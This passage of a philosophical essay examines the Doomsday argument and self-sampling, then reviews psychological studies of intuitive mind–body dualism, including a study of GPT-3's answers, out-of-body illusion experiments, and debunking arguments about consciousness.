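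new probability ∝ starting probability × *N* × (1/*N*) = starting probability.

The factor *N* comes from my existing at all, and the factor 1/*N* comes from my having this particular rank. They cancel exactly, so the chance of extinction depends only on the ordinary evidence.

Olum tests this with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. I find myself in one of the first ten rooms. Bostrom's method, with everyone in the reference class, makes heads 99% likely, while Olum's makes it 50%. Olum then compares two experiments with the same numbers. In one, the experimenter picks her ten or thousand subjects at random from a large pool of volunteers, and in the other she has promised to include me. If I find myself in one of the first ten rooms, I should think heads 50% likely in the first experiment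 and 99% likely in the second. The Doomsday argument works only if my existence is like the second experiment, as though God had to create me however the coin landed.

Even someone who believes in souls needn't accept the Doomsday argument. If God makes a new soul for each body, a short history contains fewer souls, and mine might not have been among them. To reach the argument's conclusion, a believer must also assume that my soul was certain to receive a body.

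Olum's picture might seem even more open to Hanson's complaint than Bostrom's, since a pool of possible people, most of whom never exist, looks much like a crowd of souls waiting for bodies. Bostrom objects in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that I can be a sample only from people who actually exist, because nobody could discover that they did not exist. He also imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists they need not test two theories of the universe, because one predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other and so, the philosopher claims, is a trillion times more likely.

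Olum is willing to agree with the philosopher if the theories really were equally likely before anyone counted observers. He adds that theories proposing bigger universes should perhaps start with lower probabilities. Adelstein also defends the philosopher, and argues that the alternative is worse. In a story he takes from Bostrom, Adam and Eve will have billions of descendants if they have a child. Adam firmly resolves that they will have one unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. If Adam rejects the Self-Indication Assumption, he should be almost certain that a deer will appear, since otherwise he would be one of the first two people out of billions.

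Both results are hard to believe, but neither shows whether Olum's method assumes a soul. The method doesn't have to assume one, because the calculation can treat possible people as mere possibilities, like the five faces that don't come up when someone rolls a die.

Neal gives an example in which your existence is evidence for more people, without assuming that souls wait for bodies. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child, but you don't know which city comes first or whether he had another child. Your mother was certain to have a child with him if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, so the probability that you are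 his only child is 1/3. Your mother can reach the same answer from the fact that she had his child, without considering whether she might have been you.

### Using everything one knows

Neal's own method drops the idea of sampling. He says I should take account of everything I remember, even the name of my kindergarten teacher, because irrelevant details won't change the result. But in his view I should use only the fact that *somebody* with these memories exists, and ignore the further fact that this person is me.

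The chance that any given person would have exactly my memories is a tiny number, ε. If I didn't know my birth rank, the chance that such a person existed somewhere among *N* people would be about *N* × ε, so my memories would be evidence for a larger population, as in Olum's method. Once I include my rank, the chance that the 60-billionth person has these memories is about ε, however many people come later. My memories and rank together therefore give no evidence about how many people will come later, so the Doomsday argument fails, and I can show this without choosing a reference class.

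Hanson's complaint does not apply to Neal's method. Neal himself makes a version of the complaint against Bostrom, saying that self-sampling makes sense if each person has a unique "essence" in addition to their memories, and he calls such essences "mystical". If the junk DNA example is sound, this criticism is too harsh, because a person can be unsure which of several people they are without having an essence. But Neal's method shows that someone can use all the evidence of their own life without asking whether they might have been another person.

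Brewer and colleagues think Neal's method has a drawback, because it favours heavily populated universes much as the presumptuous philosopher does. They keep his first step, the probability that a person with these memories exists, and multiply it by the chance that this person would be selected from everyone who exists. That brings back the division by *N* and the reference class. They say the selection need not be a real event, and suggest imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which of the universe's observers will run it.

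Neal's method also fails if the universe is so large that somebody with exactly my memories is bound to exist in it, because that person's existence is then no evidence for any theory. Neal sets such universes aside for most purposes, but cosmologists take some of them seriously. Tomasik suggests spreading one's confidence equally over all the people one can't tell apart from oneself. His example is a man called George, who knows only that the sky is blue and the grass is green. Many people in the universe have seen exactly that, some with black beards and some with white. George's beard has only ever been one colour, but he can't see it, so he can wonder which of these people he is and give each the same probability.

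## Whether people naturally think of the mind as separate from the body

Hanson could expect even readers who had never believed in souls to picture souls waiting for God to choose their bodies. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks such pictures come easily because of the way every human mind develops. In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), he called us "natural Cartesians". *Descartes' Mistake* (Hodge, 2008), which argues against this idea, quotes Bloom's claim that "we implicitly endorse a strong substance dualism" like that of Plato and Descartes.

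Psychologists call the tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body *intuitive dualism*. A person can have it and still believe that the mind is the brain, just as someone who knows that the earth turns still sees the sun go down. Finding out whether people have this tendency would not by itself settle whether dualism is true.

### Two systems that disagree

Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, explain Bloom's hypothesis roughly as follows:

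1. Infants have a system for understanding physical objects. It leads them to expect an object to be solid, to hold together, and to move only when something touches it.
2. People also have a system for understanding minds, which explains what others do by what they want and believe.
3. A hand is a solid object, so the first system implies that it should stay still until something pushes it.
4. When a woman reaches for her coffee, nothing seems to push her hand. The second system explains the movement by her wish for coffee.
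5. The two systems conflict, and people resolve the conflict by supposing that a wish is not a physical thing.

There is good evidence for the first step. Young infants seem to know that solid things can't pass through each other. They can keep track of how many solid objects there are, but they can't do this with sand or with objects that break in two. Newly hatched chicks seem to expect objects to be solid too, so this knowledge probably doesn't depend on culture.

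The last step is much less certain. Elisabeth of Bohemia felt the same conflict when she asked how a soul could push a body, but she was inclined to resolve it instead by supposing that the soul takes up space. Berent and Sansiveri say that their experiments don't test where dualism comes from. They cite other work by Berent, who reasoned that people who are worse at working out what others are thinking should feel the conflict less. She found weaker dualism in autistic people than in others, and in men than in women.

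*The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* reports that men were more likely than women to think a person's thoughts would carry over to a replica of the body, and less likely to think mental traits would survive death. But in many countries men are also less religious than women, which might explain the answers about death without any difference in mindreading, though it would not so easily explain the answers about the replica.

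Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, gives a slightly different version of Bloom's hypothesis, in which the two systems start out unconnected and children learn to connect minds with bodies only as they grow up. If so, the youngest children should be the strongest dualists. If dualism instead results from a conflict between the systems, it might take a few years to appear.

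### What children say about a dead mouse

In 2004, Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked what the dead mouse could still do. Even among four- to six-year-olds, most said that biological processes had stopped, for example that the mouse no longer needed food. In a second experiment, they asked children aged four to twelve about the mouse's mind. The oldest children were more likely to say that it could still think than that it could still be hungry, while the youngest were equally likely to say either.

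People often cite this study in support of Bloom, and it suggests that children readily attribute thoughts to the dead. But the children who separated thought from hunger were older, and so had had more time to hear about heaven. A child who thinks a dead mouse is still hungry is probably not imagining a mind without a body, and may just be continuing the story, in which the mouse was a talking puppet.

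Other studies suggest that young children think death ends everything. Barrett and Behne (2005) asked three- to five-year-olds in Germany and among the Shuar of Ecuador about sleeping and dead animals and people. By age four, children in both places thought that the dead, unlike sleepers, could no longer act. *Does the body survive death?*, which compares Texas with the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, cites research in which belief in a surviving mind becomes more common with age. Shtulman thinks the results from children are perhaps the strongest evidence against intuitive dualism. They are a serious problem for the version he describes, but less of one for the version in which the two systems clash.

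### Bill's grandmother

The largest study of adults is by Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, who questioned 10,195 people in 24 countries. The participants read about Bill, whose grandmother used to walk in the park with him and cook his favourite food. She falls ill and dies. In one version a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, and in the other a priest, or an equivalent figure in the local religion, tells him that she is with God. The participants then answered yes or no to six questions about what she could still do. These are the percentages who said yes, with both versions combined:

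| Can Bill's grandmother still ... | All 24 countries | India | Japan | Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| be hungry? | 5% | 28% | 3% | 2% |
| have a functioning brain? | 11% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| hear Bill's voice? | 33% | 52% | 34% | 15% |
| know his favourite food? | 42% | 65% | 59% | 17% |
| want to talk to him? | 42% | 59% | 66% | 19% |
| love him? | 59% | 73% | 75% | 31% |

The researchers counted the first three as bodily states and the last three as mental ones. On average, participants said that 47.4% of the mental states and 16.1% of the bodily states continued. The difference went in the same direction in every country. It was larger among religious people but also appeared among people who were not religious at all.

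But the most common set of answers was "no" to all six questions, both overall and in every one of the 24 countries except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore. An earlier abstract of the study, also titled *Does she still love and feel hungry?*, concluded that "intuitive materialism is the cross-cultural norm". The later version is rightly more cautious, because only 39% of participants answered "no" to everything. The other 61% said that at least one state continued, but the number of states they chose varied from one to six, so no single number was as common as zero.

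Hoogeveen and colleagues also compared these answers with what people said about life after death in general. About 19% of the sample believed in an afterlife at least a little but said that none of the grandmother's states continued. Only about 6% rejected an afterlife but said that at least one state continued. If people were intuitively dualist regardless of religion, it seems the second group should be larger. But the researchers counted anyone who chose more than the lowest point on a seven-point scale as a believer, which weakens the comparison. Someone who thinks an afterlife is barely possible can consistently answer "no" to all six questions.

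Earlier results from people who deny an afterlife supported Bloom more. In 2002, Bering found that over half of those who said the self ends at death still attributed thoughts and emotions to a dead character. According to the University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead*, even those who said that thoughts and emotions had ended took twice as long to say so as they did for other states. Bering thought this delay was important. It might show that people had to suppress an intuition, but the questions about thoughts and emotions may simply be harder. In Hoogeveen's much larger sample, only 16.9% of atheists who denied an afterlife said that any of the grandmother's states continued.

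A "yes" is also hard to interpret. Saying that the grandmother no longer loves Bill sounds as if she had stopped caring about him, which may be why love received the most "yes" answers. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest also asking about anger and jealousy to see whether people are just being kind to the dead. They add that some participants may have played along with the story, as people do with fairy tales.

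One of their results gives particular reason to doubt that these questions measure dualism. Participants looked at pairs of circles representing mind and body, which overlapped to different degrees, and chose the pair that matched their own view. Those who chose circles further apart were no more likely than the rest to distinguish the grandmother's mental states from her bodily ones. If people made that distinction because they thought of mind and body as separate, the two measures should have been related.

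In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues studied six populations, including non-Western societies with varied beliefs. They also found that people thought knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily states to continue after death. But most participants mostly answered that nothing continued, and the team concluded that the results did not support intuitive dualism. Shtulman goes further, saying that the Shuar and people from Storozhnitsa in Ukraine do not reliably separate mental from bodily states when they think about the dead, and that only Judeo-Christian adults do. The second claim is too strong, because Hoogeveen's participants in China, Japan and India also made this separation.

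A defender of Bloom could say that education has taught people to override a dualist intuition, and an experiment in Fiji gives this some support. Chudek et al. (2014) showed Fijians an animation that viewers could interpret as a mind moving into another body, and those with more Western education were less likely to interpret it that way. The results also fitted better with the idea that dualist interpretations appear early and everywhere than with the idea that people learn them from Western culture. However, giving the figures conspicuous eyes raised the proportion of dualist interpretations from 10% to 70%. People can apparently follow a story about a mind changing bodies when the picture encourages it, as film audiences do, but this doesn't show that they assume minds can change bodies.

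### Gods who eat and ghosts who drink

Shtulman and Michael Barlev argue in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods* (2021) that belief in disembodied beings doesn't mean we are natural dualists. Bloom's hypothesis that everyone sees minds as separable from bodies seems to explain very well why religions are full of gods and spirits, since it implies that a mind with no body would be easy to think about. But Shtulman argues in his 2022 article that people find such a mind hard to think about.

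Children are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that he thinks and talks. When researchers ask them to draw God, they usually draw an ordinary man, whereas adolescents are more likely to draw a cross or a beam of light. Shtulman and his colleagues also studied Hindu and Muslim children in India. Hindus depict the god Ganesha with a body, while Islam prohibits images of Allah. The younger Hindu children attributed nearly as many human properties to Allah as to Ganesha. Older Muslim children attributed far fewer to Allah, and these were mostly mental. So the children seem to have first thought of a god as having a body and later learned to think of him without one.

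Many adults never fully separate mind from body, even when they think about God. Barlev and colleagues asked people to judge statements about God as quickly as possible. Believers who accept that God is everywhere were slower and less accurate when judging whether he can occupy the space inside a boulder than the space inside a church, although their belief implies both. This is presumably because they were picturing God as a person, who could stand in a church but not in a rock. In another study, Finnish adults attributed to God 22% of the bodily properties that researchers asked about, Americans 35%, and Hindus in India 60%.

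This is good evidence that people use what they know about human beings when they think about gods. It counts strongly against the idea that children first think of minds as bodiless and add bodies later. It is weaker evidence about whether people think a mind *needs* a body, because someone asked to imagine a stranger will probably picture him wearing clothes without believing that he needs them to exist.

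Hodge makes a similar argument from the way people treat and describe the dead. If we naturally thought that the person was the soul, he says, a corpse should matter about as much as a sweet wrapper. But nearly every culture treats dead bodies with respect. Many have buried people with food, horses, slaves or guards, which a disembodied mind would have little use for. The dead in stories also have bodies of some sort. The shades that Odysseus meets in the underworld drink blood so that they can speak, and in Luke's gospel Jesus returns from the dead in the flesh.

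Bloom replies that we care for a body because it was the soul's "most prized possession", and that a grave is as close to the dead as we can get. This could explain the flowers, but it hardly explains the food and the guards. Still, a story needs characters who can be in a place and speak, and a poet would have trouble writing a conversation with a soul that had no body at all. The blog post *Are humans intuitive dualists?* also questions whether ideas of the afterlife are strong evidence about how we ordinarily understand people.

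Reincarnation is a better test, because believers say that a person can leave one body and be born in another. Yet Shtulman reports that when believers try to identify the person in a new child, they rely more on scars and birthmarks than on personality. Adults who don't believe in reincarnation do the same when researchers ask them to imagine a case. Perhaps both groups think a birthmark is harder to fake, or less likely to be a coincidence, than a quick temper. But people who thought of the self as purely mental should still find it odd for a scar to carry over to a new body.

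### The soul is not the mind

Bloom treats "mind" and "soul" as two words for one thing, but many people don't. In 2008, Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris published interviews with a large and varied group of adults. The participants generally thought the mind begins, grows and ends with the human life cycle, and is for thinking. They were less inclined to tie the soul to the life cycle and often gave it a spiritual role instead. In a reply also called *Are humans intuitive dualists?*, Hodge considers findings like this the most pressing problem for Bloom, at least in the West.

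The distinction changes what we can conclude from surveys about souls. Substance dualists believe in a soul that thinks and feels pain. A churchgoer may believe that God will judge her soul, and also that her brain does all her thinking. She believes in something non-physical, but it is not the soul that Descartes argued for, and we can learn little from her answers about how she understands experience. *We are not intuitive monists* concludes more generally that people have no "straightforward distinction between body, soul and mind".

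Researchers who don't ask about souls find a more widespread but more modest division between mind and body. In a 2021 study, 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu answered simple questions about people, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. The researchers then looked at which abilities people tended to attribute together. In all five countries, among both adults and children, abilities such as remembering formed a different group from bodily sensations such as hunger. Social emotions such as love belonged with the body in some places and with the mind in others, or formed a third group.

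Children in very different cultures distinguish thinking from bodily feeling by the middle of childhood. Their distinction is least like Descartes's in its treatment of bodily feelings, since he counted pain and hunger as states of the mind. Anyone who assigns hunger to the body is assigning an experience to it, and modern dualists hold above all that experience is not part of the body.

### Telling two things apart without separating them

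Someone who says that a beetle gets hungry but remembers nothing is distinguishing two abilities, not saying that memory could exist without a beetle. Similarly, drivers distinguish a car's speed from its bodywork without expecting the speed to continue after the car is scrapped.

Both sets of results can therefore be right. People in many cultures contrast the mind with the body, which explains why they answer differently about hunger than about love or remembering. Fewer believe that the mind could exist without the body, which explains why so many say that everything stops at death. Bloom's claim that we are natural substance dualists requires people to believe that the mind could exist without the body, but most of the evidence for his claim supports only the view that they contrast the two.

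A Finnish survey published in 2013, *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, shows that people's stated opinions divide along these lines too. The researchers adapted an older questionnaire that asked only about dualism, adding statements about the alternatives. The answers fell into three groups: that mind and body are distinct, that they are the same, and that mind and brain are different in kind but depend on each other. A person who holds the last view would distinguish sharply between mind and brain but still expect to stop thinking when her brain died. Searle and many property dualists, who don't believe in a soul, would agree with her.

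Iris Berent accepts that people's intuitions are inconsistent, but in *How to Tell a Dualist?* (2023) she argues that this is because other biases can outweigh a bias toward dualism. One of these is *essentialism*, the tendency to think that a living thing is what it is because of an inner nature that is part of its body. She asked participants which of a person's traits would appear in an exact replica of the body, and which would continue in the afterlife. They thought that knowledge, such as knowing right from wrong, was more likely than movements or emotions to continue in the afterlife, but not more likely to appear in the replica.

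A general habit of saying yes to questions about thoughts can't explain this reversal. Participants seem to connect thoughts with the body less closely than they do emotions and movements. But asking which traits would appear in the afterlife doesn't test whether participants believe in one. A person can work out what would be left if somebody survived without a body, even if she doesn't believe anyone does.

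If dualism is a bias that other biases can outweigh, almost any answer would fit the theory unless Berent can predict when each bias will be stronger. When people treat a mental trait as bodily, for example, a supporter can say that essentialism outweighed dualism. Berent's comparison of the replica with the afterlife is a start toward such predictions.

### Sorting words against the clock

When people have time to think, their answers may not reveal an intuition they have learned to distrust, so Berent and Sansiveri used a task that depends on speed. A pair of labels, such as "mind" and "airy", stays at the top of the screen while words appear one at a time below it. The participant presses a "yes" key if the word belongs under either label and a "no" key if it belongs under neither. With these labels, the correct answer is "yes" for "opinion" and "smoke" and "no" for "brick". In another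 round, the labels are "mind" and "solid", so the correct answer is "yes" for "brick" and "no" for "smoke". If someone associates minds with airy things, the round that pairs "mind" with "airy" should be easier.

The first two experiments, each with 32 students, used the labels "object" (chairs and balls) and "stuff" (water and sand). Participants sorted words for parts of the body faster and more accurately when "body" appeared on the screen with "object" rather than "stuff". For words about the mind, including thoughts such as "belief" and emotions such as "fear", the choice of label made no difference. So participants associated bodies, but not minds, with objects.

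In the other three experiments, which used "solid" and "airy", the mind words did show an effect. Participants sorted them faster and more accurately with "airy", and did better on the body words with "solid". The 60 participants in Experiment 4 and the 80 in Experiment 5 also rated statements about mind and body and about the afterlife from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and high scores meant dualism. Berent and Sansiveri then looked separately at those who averaged below 3 on both sets of statements.

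| | Experiment 4 | Experiment 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People below 3 on both sets | 16 | 28 |
| Their average on mind and body | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Their average on the afterlife | 2.28 | 2.58 |
| More accurate on mind words with "airy"? | Yes | Yes |
| Faster on mind words with "airy"? | No difference | Yes |

The researchers published their plan for Experiment 5 in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the data. The effect on accuracy was large and appeared both times, even though the groups were small. Berent and Sansiveri call these people closet dualists. They compare the hidden attitude to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an *alief*, a reaction that persists despite one's beliefs, such as disgust at vomit one knows is rubber.

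The paper describes the 16 people in Experiment 4 as "staunch" physicalists, but their average score of 2.65 is barely on the physicalist side of neutral. Smart would presumably have scored close to 1. The experiments show that people who lean slightly against dualism still link mind words with "airy", but not that convinced physicalists do.

### Whether the task measures beliefs or words

The mind words in the last three experiments, "knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion", are all abstract nouns, while "hand" and "brick" name physical objects. "Inflation" and "justice" would probably also go better with "airy" than with "solid", so the results may reflect how people think about abstract things in general rather than dualism about the mind. Researchers could test this by running the same task with abstract words unrelated to the mind. It would also help to include words for experiences,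 such as "pain" and "itch", since physicalists and dualists disagree mainly about experience, not about opinions.

The airy words ("wind", "fume", "smoke" and "steam") name physical things. Twenty people rated the label "airy" as closer to "ethereal" than to "material", which supports how Berent and Sansiveri interpret it. But linking thoughts with smoke may only mean that thoughts seem hard to grasp. English has similar associations, such as "hot air" for empty talk, and "spirit" comes from the Latin for breath. But English also has "solid" arguments and "firm" beliefs, so its idioms don't consistently link thought with air.

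Associations of this kind can exist without any belief behind them. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues tested a program that had learned only which words tend to occur near each other in a huge collection of text. It reproduced many of the associations that people show in timed sorting tasks, including the link between flowers and pleasant things. A reader could pick up the link between "idea" and "airy" in the same way.

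In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2024) looked for dualism in two OpenAI language models that learned from text, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now long out of date. They chose language models because these have no inborn system for reasoning about objects or minds. They told each model, for example, that John can distinguish right from wrong and is having a brain scan, and asked whether this trait would show up in the scan. Of the 80 traits, 40 were thoughts, like this one, and the rest were actions or emotions. Since every mental state involves the brain, the answer should always be yes.

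On average, GPT-3 answered "yes" 54% of the time when asked whether thoughts would show up, and 63% of the time for the other traits. The gap was much larger in GPT-3.5, at 5% and 88%. Much of that gap came from the word "thought" in the question. When the researchers left out the word and named only the ability, the rates were 68% and 88%. With another wording, the model said "no" to everything. Twenty people who answered a version without the word "thought" said "yes" 34% of the time for thoughts and 58% for the other traits.

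The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether John would keep these traits after he died. It answered "no" every time, even when told to assume an afterlife. The model had therefore learned to contrast thoughts with the brain, but not to answer that minds outlive bodies. Twenty people who answered a similar question, without assuming an afterlife, also mostly said "no", but were slightly more likely to say "yes" about thoughts than about the other traits. This makes it more plausible that the contrast and the belief in survival are separate.

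Berent and Sansiveri conclude that someone could in principle learn a contrast between mind and body from experience alone, and that those who trace it to inborn systems now have more to prove. This is fair, and they add that people may not learn the contrast that way. A child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on, and sees hands reach for cups long before she can read. The brain-scan questions also differ from the sorting task, so the models' answers don't show that the link between "mind" and "airy" is only verbal. And people wrote the texts that the models learned from. If Bloom is right about people, their writing would be full of the contrast, and a model would learn it without needing the two systems that produced it.

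## Whether the persistence of the intuition counts as evidence

People who believe that the mind is what the brain does may still feel that they are inside a body, looking out through its eyes. Berent and Sansiveri's closet dualists, who linked mind words with "airy" while tending to reject dualism, may be a mild example. If arguments never remove the feeling, it can look like evidence that the self is separate from the body.

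### A feeling that outlasts the belief

A glass walkway that opened in 2007 juts out seventy feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) points out that visitors must believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet some cling to the side. Their reaction is an alief, like the disgust at rubber vomit, rather than self-deception or forgetting that the glass is solid. She says a typical alief links a way of seeing a situation with an emotion and an urge to act. Here, seeing a long drop is linked with fear and an urge to get off.

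Gendler also describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled the bottles themselves, one as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, although they knew that its label was true. Apparently, the word "poison" can trigger an alief even when "not" comes before it. Similarly, someone who hears that there is no little person inside her head may picture one anyway.

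Feeling like the occupant of a body doesn't come with an obvious emotion or urge to act, so it is not a typical alief, though Gendler allows for atypical ones. Miyazono notes in *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Gendler's claims are controversial. But Gendler's examples show that a reaction can survive a firm belief that it is mistaken, whether or not we call it an alief.

Visual illusions persist in the same way. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, and they still look unequal after you measure them. The philosopher Keith Frankish (2016) says in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that experience is similar, since deciding that certain features of it are illusory does not change how it seems from the inside.

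However, lines that really are unequal also keep looking unequal, no matter how often someone insists that they match. The persistence of a feeling is therefore poor evidence of whether it is accurate. Knowing what causes the feeling would help more.

### Moving the self out of the body

According to *Inducing out-of-body experiences* (Blanke, 2006), about one in ten healthy people has had an out-of-body experience. They typically seem to look down at their own body.

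In *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions*, Blanke (2002) describes deliberately inducing out-of-body experiences in a patient. Doctors were passing small currents into her brain to evaluate her for epilepsy treatment. When they stimulated the right angular gyrus, a fold towards the back of the brain, she repeatedly seemed to leave her body. She said she could see herself lying in bed, but only her legs and lower trunk. Stimulation there also made her arm and legs seem to change and her whole body seem to move. Blanke suggests that her brain had failed to combine signals from the body with those from the organs of balance.

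Another patient, with electrodes in his brain, felt that he was about fifty centimetres behind his body and to the left, for seventeen seconds on average. But he still saw the room from where his eyes were, so a person can feel outside their body without seeming to see from outside it.

Healthy people can have a similar experience without any current. In Ehrsson (2007), *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, participants sat wearing a head-mounted display that showed live video from two cameras two metres behind them, so they saw their own backs as somebody sitting there would. Ehrsson touched each participant's chest with a plastic rod, out of view, while moving another rod towards a point just below the cameras. To the participant, the second rod seemed to be touching the chest of a body at the cameras.

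After two minutes, eighteen people rated ten statements from −3 to +3. They agreed with the statements that described the illusion and rejected the others. One had remarked, "I was sitting over there, behind myself."

In a second experiment, with twelve people, Ehrsson swung a hammer at the point below the cameras, where it could not hurt anybody. He compared rods that moved together with rods that moved alternately. People sweated more at the sight of the hammer after the rods had moved together, as electrodes on their fingers showed. Their average ratings also differed:

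| | Rods moved together | Rods moved alternately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt located behind the image of themselves (−3 to +3) | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Felt themselves float to the cameras (−3 to +3) | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Anxiety at the hammer (1 to 10) | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The first two rows come from the earlier group of eighteen. People felt that they were somewhere else, but not that they had travelled there. They might have guessed which ratings Ehrsson hoped for, but the sweating would have been harder to fake. To check whether they had just learned to expect a touch whenever they saw one, he also touched their real shoulders in full view, so that sight and touch again matched. They sweated less at the hammer in this condition.

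Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007), in *Video ergo sum*, moved people's sense of location the other way. Their camera was also about two metres behind the participant, as Discover's *How To Excuse Yourself from Your Body* explains, but an experimenter stroked the person's back. The participant felt the strokes while seeing them land on a body that appeared to be in front. When the felt and seen strokes matched, people felt as if that body was theirs. The researchers then moved them and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing, and they overshot towards where the body had appeared.

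A similar view of their own back thus shifted people's sense of where they were backwards in one laboratory and forwards in the other, depending on where they saw the touches. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, divide the sense of being a bodily self into three parts: that this body is mine, that I am here, and that I see the world from here. Researchers later used a robot to repeat the stroking on people in a brain scanner. Activity where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, close to the area that Blanke had stimulated, changed along with people's sense of where they were.

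Nobody in these experiments left their body, but some felt vividly that they had. The vividness of an out-of-body experience is therefore no evidence that anything left the body. Likewise, feeling that one is just behind one's eyes is poor evidence of an occupant there. Dualists who think the brain supplies the soul's perceptions can accept this. The experiments also explain only where people feel they are. A woman who feels she is exactly where her body is may still think that she *has* the body and is not identical with it.

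### Mary's rose and the brain scan

Berent (2024) argues in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* that much of the mystery of consciousness comes from two habits of thought, intuitive dualism and essentialism, which lead people to opposite conclusions about two stories. In the zombie story, people compare experience with a body, so experience seems non-physical. In the story of Mary, who sees colour for the first time, they compare seeing with knowing. Knowledge seems even less bodily than seeing, which we do with our eyes, so Mary's new experience seems physical.

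*The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) describes five experiments that tested Mary's story. In the main questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how transformative an experience would be and how likely it was to "show up" in a brain scan. Berent did not test the zombie story, but inferred what people would think of it from research on intuitive dualism.

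One experiment, with 57 people in the analysis, compared Mary with Susan, a painter with a superb feel for colour who takes a crash course in its science. People thought that seeing a red rose would transform Mary and show up in her brain. They did not think Susan's new knowledge would do either.

Perhaps they were thinking only of Mary's eyes. So in another experiment, 29 people imagined Mary seeing the rose either clearly or in a flash too brief for her to notice. They thought the clear view was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. The more transformative they thought it, the surer they tended to be that it would show up in her brain, with a correlation of 0.51. When Berent repeated this with 56 people, the correlation was 0.63.

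She concludes that if experience seems physical in one story and non-physical in another, these intuitions can't be a reliable guide to what it is. They may be like the intuitions about Williams's machine, in that they changed when he described the same procedure differently. But when two intuitions conflict, at least one is wrong, and the other may be right. The conflict is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that experience is physical.

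It is also doubtful that people judged Mary's experience to be physical, since they could expect it to show up on a brain scan without thinking it is part of the brain. Chalmers thinks that experience is non-physical but accompanies brain activity, so he too would expect Mary's scan to change. The question tests whether people connect experience with the brain, not whether they think it is nothing more than brain activity. Berent admits that she had to add assumptions to Chalmers's theory to predict what ordinary readers would say, and that these assumptions may be wrong.

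*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a more direct test, a survey that asked whether consciousness is made of something physical, whether physical things are enough to produce it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. The survey asked the same questions about digestion. People generally described digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. So the intuition that consciousness is non-physical and the opposite intuition are both common.

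### The debunking argument

Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why consciousness puzzles us the *meta-problem*. In Chalmers (2018), *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, he says that it is in principle an ordinary scientific problem, since it is about what people say and judge. Philosophers use the word *debunking* for arguments that move from the cause of a belief to the conclusion that we shouldn't rely on it. Applied to the separate self, such an argument runs:

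1. There is a full explanation of why people feel separate from their bodies, and it does not mention a separate self.
2. If a feeling has a full explanation that does not mention what the feeling is about, it is no evidence that the thing exists.
3. So the feeling of being separate is no evidence of a separate self.

Nobody has yet established premise 1. Bloom's two systems might explain the feeling, but so might other explanations. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, looks for one in the role such intuitions play in social life. However, anyone who thinks that physical causes account for everything our bodies do must believe that something physical also explains why people say they feel separate from their bodies.

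The usual reply is that explaining why someone holds a belief does not refute it. A girl may believe that the earth is round only because her teacher said so, and the earth is still round. But the argument this reply answers concludes only that feeling like a soul in a body is not evidence for the belief that we are souls, not that the belief is false.

Premise 2 has a more serious problem, which Chalmers illustrates with tables. A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing my brain, without mentioning the table, but my belief is still well founded because the table caused the brain activity. So premise 2 holds only if the thing plays no part in producing the feeling, and premise 1 must then be the claim that no soul plays a part in producing it.

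A dualist who thinks souls act on brains will deny this, but she needs another reason to think her soul caused the feeling, since her brain could have produced it alone. She can't use the feeling to show that souls affect brains and also use their effect on brains to show that the feeling is trustworthy. If souls instead have no effect on brains, people would say they felt separate whether or not they had souls.

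### Intuitions on the physicalist side

A dualist may answer that physicalist intuitions have psychological causes too. If essentialism makes experience seem bodily, that intuition is no better a guide to the truth than one caused by a bias towards dualism. Frankish (2022) accepts this in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories*, saying that finding zombies inconceivable would show only that we *think* of consciousness as physical. In the *Zombie Intuitions* experiments, the word itself influenced people's answers, which differed when the researchers wrote "duplicate" instead of "zombie".

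This is a good reply to a physicalist who relies on intuition. But the main arguments for physicalism concern the causes of bodily movements and the effects of changing the brain, and they would be just as good even if everyone found physicalism absurd. Dualists also have arguments that don't rely on feeling separate from the body, such as the one from the unity of experience, and debunking the feeling does not weaken those arguments.

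In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) doubts that explaining why people find consciousness mysterious will help at all. He argues that each of the main positions on consciousness can explain this, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. This may be true of experience, but it is less true of souls that act on the brain, because precise enough measurements might detect their effects.

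### Whether experience could be an illusion too

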